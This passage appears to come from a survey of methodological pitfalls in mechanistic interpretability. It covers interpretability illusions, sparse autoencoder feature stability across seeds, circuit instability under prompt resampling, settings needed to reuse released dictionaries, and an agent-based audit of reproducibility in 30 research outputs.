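In practice, one algorithm for the small network stayed at an IIA of around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. More importantly, a map trained on IOI sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on new names is therefore a good way to detect a map that has memorised its answers.

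Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, because a large enough probe could learn random tags. They never agreed on how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule for maps either. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise studying how accuracy changes with complexity. A paper that uses a non-linear map should at least report the map's size, the scores of simpler maps, and the score of the same map on a random network. A paper that uses only linear maps should present linearity as an assumption, since the experiment did not test it.

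### A direction that changes the answer for the wrong reason

Restricting the search to single directions does not remove the problem. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h'=h+\left(v^{\top}h_{\text{donor}}-v^{\top}h\right)v$$

Patching along $v$ can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't store the feature along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when $v$ mixes two directions that don't carry the feature to the output. One is disconnected, meaning that the activation along it differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later components. The other is dormant, meaning that the activation along it is the same for both inputs, but changing it would affect later components. Patching along $v$ uses the difference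 in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run on 3, along an equal mixture of the first two units. The hidden units change from $(3,0,3)$ to $(4,1,3)$, and the output becomes $2\times1+3=5$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output.

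The researchers then looked for this illusion in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which relies on gradient descent, to look for a direction that carries the order of the names. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

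| Place | Whole activation | Direction found | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of this effect vanished when the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect later layers, was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. The MLP block compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Patching the MLP direction alone made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, but Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size still matters because several such components could together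 change the answer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the method for finding illusions could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

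Makelov and colleagues concede something close to the first objection for their toy network. Rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes the mixed direction the one that carries the signal, so calling it illusory depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Another possible explanation is that the MLP block carries the feature twice, in two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that such a direction exists in every MLP block between two components that communicate a feature.

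According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply also points out that the explanations found by distributed alignment search still allow prediction and control, and the dispute is resolved once each side states its goals. The MLP direction is good evidence that a researcher can influence the answer through that block, but poor evidence that the model normally does so. Stating goals settles only part of the dispute, because it can't answer the empirical question of whether the training and evaluation caused the effect. A paper that reports a direction should include the effect of patching the whole component and the effect of the direction without its disconnected part, both of which take little compute to measure.

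### Two accounts of networks that learned group operations

Sometimes conflicting explanations are both partly right. A group operation combines two elements into a third. For instance, reordering five cards and then reordering them again has the same effect as a single reordering. For small networks trained on such operations, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the computation through matrices that represent the group's elements, while Stander and colleagues (2024) explained it through cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group.

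Both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for auditing interpretability research, because nobody could tell which account to trust until a third paper unified them. They say both accounts were partially correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. The third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), describes a different circuit and checks it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy.

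Reporting the two accounts as equally good would have been a mistake here, because a better explanation existed. A researcher who proposes a new account of a network that others have already explained should test the old and new accounts on the same networks, with the same measure, and look for cases where their predictions differ.

### "A circuit" or "the circuit"

Researchers who can't rule out rival explanations can still word their claim to match the evidence. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) does this in a study of Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed running state through the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. A gate in each head controls how strongly a token changes that state. The gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a text.

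Jiang and Zhang used a probe to pick out heads whose gates respond to the opening marker and to no other class of token they checked. They chose a second set of heads based on the highest activations. In the version with 2.7 billion parameters, only 13 of the 254 heads in the second set were also in the first. The table shows how much the model's loss rose when they ablated each set, compared with ablating the same number of random heads. The loss is in nats, and a rise of one nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

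| Heads ablated | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Ablating the second set of heads did at least as much damage as ablating the first, so a paper that used only one probe would have had no grounds for calling its heads "the circuit". The shared heads don't account for the whole effect. In every column, when they are excluded, ablating the rest of at least one set still does more damage than ablating random heads.

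However, both remaining sets do so in only one column, for line breaks in the larger model. The evidence for two separate sets is much weaker in the other three columns. The case also differs from the two-route example, where ablating A alone changes nothing because B takes over. In Mamba-2, ablating either set does damage, as one would expect if both were parts of a single larger circuit. The modest title fits the evidence, but each set may be incomplete rather than one of several complete circuits. Keeping one set and ablating everything else would help to tell which is true.

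The heads' gates were also a poor guide to how the heads affect the output. Disturbing the gate signal that the probe reads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. An accurate claim would therefore be that these heads' output matters for predictions near boundary tokens, and that a largely different set of heads matters at least as much. Jiang and Zhang recommend that anyone who locates a circuit in such a model with one probe should repeat the search with a different kind of probe and ablate the heads that only one of the probes found. In their experiments this took two extra ablation runs.

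### Realists and pragmatists

Whether a tie between explanations matters depends on what the explanation is for. On the realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm and the researcher's job is to find it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings. For a realist, a tie means the work is unfinished, since evidence that fits two algorithms equally well can't establish either.

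A realist's paper should therefore list the explanations that still fit and suggest experiments that might separate them. It should also state which assumptions excluded the others, such as a restriction to linear maps or a shortlist of two algorithms. Some researchers want to require papers to disclose such assumptions. A preference for simplicity is a reasonable assumption of this kind, but Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. If there are too many explanations to list, the paper can report what they have in common. For example, if all 85 circuits found in a search contained the same neuron, that would be a firmer finding than any one circuit.

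Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model, so they can often accept several explanations that fit equally well. Physicists likewise accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues cite as theories that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

The circuits {A} and {B} make different predictions about interventions. Either component can be used to detect contracts, but someone who trusts the circuit {A} and ablates A to stop the model from writing "hereinafter" will find that nothing has changed. A pragmatist can safely ignore a tie only if the rival explanations lead to the same decision for the intended use. A pragmatist's paper should therefore name that use, test the explanation on it, and report whether any rival that fits the evidence would have led to a different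 decision.

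## Do the same features and circuits appear when the analysis is repeated?

When several explanations fit equally well, which one a researcher finds can depend on chance. SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations may produce a different dictionary. If a latent for legal language appears in only one run out of ten, it is weak evidence that the model itself has a separate direction for such language. Circuit analysis has a similar problem, because a new sample of prompts can change which components look important.

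### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so latent 412 in one run has no reason to correspond to latent 412 in another. Researchers therefore compare the latents' decoder directions. Suppose two runs produce three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| First run | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Leases | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
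| Baseball | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

One-to-one matching picks the set of pairs with the highest total cosine similarity, which the standard Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here it pairs legal language with P (0.95), leases with Q (0.65) and baseball with R (0.72). The runs share two of the three latents at a threshold of 0.7, all three at 0.6, and only one at 0.8.

The result also depends on the matching rule. If each latent is matched to its nearest neighbour, even one already matched to another latent, the leases latent also matches P, with a similarity of 0.75. All three latents then count as shared between the runs at a threshold of 0.7, although P can hardly represent both legal language and leases.

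Most studies use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to match features. This is far above chance in a large model, but two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart. Chance similarity is higher in smaller networks. The nearest of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.27, so an average of 0.35 between best matches would be weak evidence that the same features reappeared.

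### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed for the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between the SAEs by decoder direction, then separately by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

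By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching hardly changed the result. The cosine similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the threshold matters less than it does in the small example above.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Frequently active latents tended to recur and rarely active ones tended not to, though there were exceptions in both groups.

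A latent without a counterpart can still have a good label. One latent's label described words common in "formal and legal language, such as disclaimers, licensing terms, and court documents", and its detection score was 0.91. Its match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.27, and the match's label, about punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and shared latents had better scores on average. Still, someone who had trained only the first SAE would have had no sign that another seed might not produce the legal-language latent.

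Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its large public collection, started from the same seed. When researchers compare two of these SAEs, latents may therefore match partly because both SAEs had the same starting point.

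### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even though the second SAE covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary contains the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another contains

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2)$$

These are also three perpendicular directions of length one. Each has a cosine of 2/3 with its best match, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries have no features in common. Yet they span the same space, and any activation in it can be written as a combination of either set. If the activations don't favour one set of directions, the seed may determine which set the SAE learns.

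Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested how far this explains the disagreement between seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and again changed only the initial weights. For latent $i$ in one SAE, they estimated the probability that a similar latent appears in another run:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine}\ge0.7}{95}$$

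They called a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable, though the paper gives slightly different shares for what appears to be the same setting. These shares varied widely across 27 combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, with the unstable share ranging from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M. The share in one SAE is therefore a poor predictor of the share in another.

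Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded mostly to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of unstable latents' labels and 11% of stable latents' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable and 32% of stable labels. In a test on 100 latents, GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

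The researchers then removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in how often they were active. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

The subspace that best described the unstable directions in one run described those in other runs almost as well, so the directions were not scattered at random. But this subspace is large. By the paper's measure, the unstable directions spread over about 60–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture 60–65% of the squared length of any set of directions, so chance would explain part of the high overlap.

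In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run. It did about as well on other runs, with an F1 score of around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable. Artificial data produced the same pattern. When 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, the SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

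These results make some claims about unstable latents defensible. A paper could reasonably claim that GPT-2 has a reproducible region for word fragments, but not that a particular latent is GPT-2's detector for words beginning with "Tor". Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have shown a possible mechanism but have not proved that it produces every unstable latent.

Stability also helped distinguish a trained GPT-2 from a null control with random weights. When the researchers trained SAEs on the random model, latents could still get high detection scores, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, but a far smaller share of them was stable.

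### Making dictionaries agree

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of an SAE. If dictionaries agree, researchers can reuse labels instead of starting again with each new SAE. Agreement also gives outsiders some reason to trust latents from an SAE trained on private data, which they can't inspect. Their proposed measure is the average cosine after one-to-one matching:

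$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1n\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\big(a_i,b_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two runs' directions and $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. The three-latent example scores 0.77.

Song and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired latents for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and they present this as evidence that high consistency is attainable. The average would also be about 0.80 if 71% of the pairs were identical and the other 29% had a cosine of 0.3, so it should not be read as 80% of latents recurring. A paper that reports this average should also show the distribution.

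They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If every activation combines exactly $k$ features, and an SAE with a suitable dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, that dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its directions. But the theorem relies on a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations, where $n$ is the number of latents. That is 940,800 activations for just 16 latents with three active, and vastly more for a real SAE. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

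On artificial data with 16 features, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. This is the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's ranking on language models. The artificial test suited TopK, since each activation contained at most three features and the SAE kept exactly three latents active. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 side with Paulo and Belrose:

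| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the more stable designs reconstruct less well. More training does not eliminate instability, since about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by pooling latents from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those that recurred most often and briefly training the new dictionary. The resulting SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one and did slightly better on sparse probing and interpretation, but slightly worse on two other tests. The method's drawback is that it requires training several SAEs to produce one.

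Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a remedy that takes less compute, a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and used a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's to decide which latents were shared. The penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%.

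Much of this increase came from a smaller denominator. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, the penalty reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents rose too, from at most about 330 to about 600, but by much less than the percentage did. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one to check.

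They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But they steered only with latents that had a valid label, which was 185 of 300 with the penalty and all 300 without it. If they had also tried the 115 unlabelled latents and all had failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8%.

### Similar scores from different latents

Good results on standard tests do not guarantee that the latents will recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million activations, and several other scores showed no clear trend.

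The latents themselves kept changing. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same counterpart" means the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner, and "shared" means both cosine similarities are also above 0.7.

| Activations | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
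| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Pairing a latent from one sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a latent from another is weak evidence that both represent the same feature. In one pair, the latent from the small SAE responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The main results don't include a second SAE trained on 500 million activations with a new seed, which would show how much overlap to expect at best. If two such SAEs shared only 35% of their latents, 29% would be close to the best possible result. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely with independent seeds. If the runs did share starting weights, the table probably overstates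 how well the latents would match across seeds.

They sensibly advise that a small amount of data may be enough for reconstruction, but that anyone making a claim about an individual latent should check that it recurs. Reporting poor agreement is not enough if the paper then relies on single latents. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on networks that solve physical equations. Across three SAE seeds, matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.33–0.37, not far above chance for dictionaries of that size, and only 1–2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The paper nevertheless describes one latent as encoding the whole path of a moving wave.

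Patil and colleagues reply that the effects of ablating such latents stay similarly localised across separately trained networks. But they pick latents from the first SAE for each network, so they don't test whether a second SAE on the same network would contain an equally good latent.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Automated methods for finding circuits usually estimate how much each edge matters on each prompt, average the estimates and keep the highest-scoring edges. EAP-IG estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the difference between its activations on the original and donor prompts by a gradient averaged over several steps between the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts and settings.

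The researchers used three tasks, including IOI and greater-than, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. To simulate new samples of prompts, they bootstrapped the original dataset, drawing 100 datasets from it with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. In separate experiments, they reworded prompts, drew new ones, changed the strength of the noise that corrupts the input, replaced the mean with the median, and switched between EAP-IG and related methods.

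For two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have a Jaccard index of 60/140, or 0.43. Large circuits overlap more by chance. If two circuits each contain a random fifth of the model's edges, their index will be about 0.11.

Méloux and colleagues report that circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change, and that no method was consistently more stable than the others. They attribute part of this instability to real variation in edge effects between prompts. On IOI in GPT-2, the effects varied greatly even when they measured every edge exactly instead of using EAP-IG's approximation.

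An edge may really matter more on some prompts than on others, so that variation is not necessarily a fault. For a claim about the average effect, what matters is the standard error, which falls as the number of prompts grows. Suppose two edges have average effects of 0.050 and 0.048, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.003. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher in about a third of samples. If the cut-off falls between the two edges, the circuits from those samples will include the weaker edge and leave out the stronger one.

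More prompts can fix instability from resampling, but not disagreement between settings, since a different donor prompt or ablation can change what the researcher is measuring. Papers should therefore report the two separately. For resampling, a list of how often each edge appears in 100 circuits is more informative than any single circuit. An edge that appears 98 times is a much safer basis for a claim than one that appears 55 times, even if both are in the published diagram.

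### From one model to another

All of these repetitions keep the language model fixed. Whether a mechanism also exists in another model is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "the same mechanism" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- they do the same job;
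- they appear at the same stage of training;
- they occupy similar positions in the network;
- they interact with other components in the same way;
- they have a similar geometry in the weights or activations.

Trott tested the second and third on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly every case, this attention pattern emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. It emerged slightly earlier and became stronger in the larger models. The position of the strongest heads was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

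The results therefore give some support, beyond a single seed, to the claim that Pythia models develop previous-token heads early in training, but not to a claim about a particular head in layer 3. The correlations (0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes) are weaker evidence about timing than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, and chose a simple mechanism that most language models probably need.

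Trott argues that even if automated methods could search each new model for its own circuits, researchers would still need a way to describe what the results have in common. Comparing seeds is impossible for most models because developers release only one. Pythia is one of the few exceptions. A paper about a single model should name that model in its claim, and a paper that makes claims about "language models" should test several.

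### Reporting repeated runs

Barez and colleagues recommend that SAE papers report stability across seeds, along with the shares of dead and duplicate latents. Readers also need to know what changed between runs. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures leave out any variation that a new sample of text would add.

For the legal latent, an adequate report might read: "We trained ten SAEs on the same data with different initial weights. The latent's nearest neighbour had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in seven of the other nine SAEs (95% interval 40–97%), and at least 0.9 in four." The paper should also give the share of the whole dictionary that is stable, state whether that share counts dead latents, and report the same figures for SAEs trained on a random network.

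The confidence interval matters because a few runs can't establish that a latent is stable. If a latent reappears in all five reruns, its probability of reappearing could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, since $0.55^5$ is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the probability is at least 95%, the latent would have to reappear in all of 59 reruns. Few groups can train a large SAE that many times, but even two or three extra seeds will reveal many latents that don't recur.

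If the legal latent does not recur, the researcher can test a claim about a subspace instead. She could use labelled legal texts to choose a small set of latents from each new SAE. On fresh texts, she would then test whether the set detects legal language and whether ablating its span makes the model worse at completing contracts, using random sets of the same size as a null control. If the legal sets pass both tests in every run, the paper can claim that the model uses a reproducible subspace for legal language, but it should not present any one latent as a unit that the model itself uses.

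## Can an outsider rerun the work from what was released?

Training several SAEs is expensive, so most people who want to study a legal latent will download someone else's trained dictionary and its labels. They can then test the latent on new texts or against a simpler method, as long as it behaves on their computer as it did for the original researchers. That depends on several settings, and a wrong one often changes the results without an error message.

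### Reusing a downloaded latent

Researchers train an SAE on activations from one version of a model at one hook point, the exact place where they read or change activations. The table lists what has to match, or at least be known, before someone reuses a latent.

| Setting | How a mismatch arises | Likely symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The SAE's authors used the base model, and the user loads the chat version | Worse reconstruction |
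| Layer and hook point | "Layer 12" may mean before or after the layer, and some libraries count from zero | Much worse reconstruction |
| Activation scaling | The authors divided activations by a constant, and the user doesn't | Far too many or too few active latents |
| First token | The authors left it out of training, and the user includes it | A huge error on one token |
| Numerical precision | A 16-bit format rounds 4.01 to 4, which is a latent's threshold | Weakly active latents switch on or off |
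| Training data | The SAE learned from web pages, and the user studies contracts | Worse reconstruction on the new texts only |
| Library version | An update changes how the library loads the model | Different results from the same script |
| Label source | The labels belong to another training run of the same SAE | Labels that don't fit the latents' top texts |

A mistake in scaling can get past some ordinary checks. Suppose the authors divided every activation by 10 before training, and the legal latent's activity is

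$$z=\max\left(0,\ \frac{w^{\top}h}{10}-4\right)$$

If $w^{\top}h$ is 60 on a lease and 20 on a recipe, the latent has an activity of 2 on the lease and is inactive on the recipe. Someone who forgets to divide by 10 gets 56 and 16, so the latent seems to respond to recipes as well. But the lease still scores higher than the recipe, so the latent's AUROC may look normal. The opposite mistake, dividing activations for an SAE trained on unscaled ones, could leave the latent inactive on every text.

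Two groups could report very different reconstruction scores for the same SAE just because one of them skipped the first token, whose activation is often far larger than any other. In a 128-token passage where the first activation has a length of 3,000 and the rest have a length of 100, the first token accounts for 88% of the total squared length. An SAE that reproduces 85% of the squared length of the other activations, but nothing of the first, would score 85% if the first token is skipped and about 11% if it is included. With that token included, an SAE that reproduced only the first token would score 88%.

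Library updates can be harder to trace because some change a model's activations without changing its output. For example, many models subtract the average of an activation's entries before each layer uses it, so a library can do the same subtraction earlier. An activation of (3, 1, 2) then becomes (1, −1, 0), and a latent computed from the first entry gets 1 as input instead of 3.

Authors could prevent most of these mistakes by publishing one short passage with the length of each activation vector, the latents active on each token and their values. A user who gets the same numbers, within rounding error, has almost certainly matched the model, hook point, scaling and treatment of the first token. This check doesn't cover training data or labels, which authors have to describe separately. They should also give the seed, so that users know which SAEs share a starting point, as those in Gemma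 Scope do.

### Putting an activation into another model

Bauer and colleagues describe a real case in which scaling affected the results of their activation oracles. To ask an oracle about another model's activation $v$, a researcher has to insert $v$ somewhere in the oracle's own computation. Bauer and colleagues rescale $v$ to the length of the activation $h$ already there and add the two:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

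where $\alpha$ is the injection strength. If $h$ has a length of 50 and $v$ has a length of 400, adding $v$ unchanged would swamp $h$, while rescaling makes the two equal when $\alpha$ is 1. Natural language autoencoders insert activations differently. They replace the token's embedding with the activation multiplied by a fixed number.

On Qwen3-8B, every run that used replacement did significantly worse than runs that used the formula, though Bauer and colleagues did not run a formal ablation of this choice. Increasing the strength made little difference to most scores but raised the score on a hallucination test from 79% to 85%. Someone who rebuilt the oracle from a description that left out the strength could score six points lower on that test and wrongly attribute the gap to the method.

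### MechEvalAgent's test of 30 research outputs

Mismatched settings matter only if the code and data are available. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined how often interpretability research can be rerun from what its authors supply. They built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that run on the coding tool Claude Code and mark each item on a checklist as pass or fail.

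Some of the agents compare the plan with the code and the results with the conclusions, and another runs the code block by block. A different agent, in a new session and without the original report, repeats the experiment from the plan, code and instructions. A separate agent then compares the new results with the old ones, allowing a difference of 5%. Another agent tests whether the finding holds on a new model and a new input, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

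Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 research outputs. Ten were human-written repositories from published projects, including well-known work on locating and editing facts in GPT models. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten repeated known results and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. Errors in running the code were common, often because of missing packages or activations of the wrong shape. The most common failure was a lack of error bars or significance tests, which affected all 20 agent-made outputs and four of the ten human repositories. The human repositories did only slightly better overall, passing 78.9% of checks compared with about 75% for the agents' outputs.

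The failures differ greatly in how much harm they do:

| Research output | Made by | Defect | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing concepts from a model | People | No code for the probing experiments or the tests against attacks | Rerun the main method, but not these tests |
| How models track characters' beliefs | People | A notebook for one set of causal experiments is an invalid file | Try to repair the file |
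| A circuit for completing acronyms | AI agent | The report doesn't say that a metric covers only the first 20 examples | Calculate it on all the examples |
| The IOI circuit | AI agent | The report says the results "strongly support" the hypothesis, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance | Reject the conclusion |

The notebook lacks the closing brackets that its file format requires, which may take a minute to fix. The missing scripts are a more serious defect, because an outsider would have to guess what the original researchers did. (Bai and colleagues looked at both repositories in January 2026, and their owners may have changed them since.)

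In the acronym case, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72. The difference is about 9% of the original value, so the result failed the 5% test in all three evaluation runs. But the original figure came from only 20 examples, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the higher value is not evidence against the circuit. The agent should still have reported the number of examples, because leaving it out made a very imprecise figure look exact.

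Running the original script again would not have exposed this problem, because it would have returned 0.66 every time. MechEvalAgent found the problem by writing new code from the instructions. An independent rewrite takes longer than a rerun, but it can reveal mistakes and undisclosed choices that a rerun would repeat.

### How much the failure counts mean

The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the reproducibility checks include whether any code is redundant or irrelevant to the project's goal, and untidy code can still give the right answer. Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. Ten reproducibility items apply to every output, so a sound output has 30 chances to fail. If the evaluator wrongly fails 2% of sound items in each run, and its errors are independent, 45% of sound outputs would fail at least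 one item. When Bai and colleagues used the majority verdict of the three runs instead, more items passed, but the most common failures stayed the same.

Three of the paper's authors also completed the same checklist. Each output had only one judge, so there is no measure of how often two judges would have agreed. The judges recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others.

Much depends on whether the 51 are real. If they all are, there were 138 failures in total, of which the agent found 86% and the people 63%. If none are, 43% of the agent's findings were false alarms. Some were probably matters of interpretation, since people and the agent agreed on only 30–40% of verdicts about redundant code. Others hold up well, such as the undisclosed 20 examples, which the human judge missed. The judges rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were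 rating their own system. Outside experts who didn't know which failures came from the agent could settle the matter. (The paper has a discrepancy of its own here. An appendix says that the agent alone found an average of 4.57 issues per output, which would be about 137 in all.)

Bai and colleagues emphasise that the agent agreed with the judges on more than 80% of verdicts, but an evaluator that passed every item could do about as well. The checklist has about 20 items per output, or roughly 600 in total, so if each of the 87 failures is one item, such an evaluator would agree with the judges about 85% of the time. The 67 shared failures are much better evidence of agreement, because an evaluator that passed everything would share none, and one that failed 118 items at random would share about 17.

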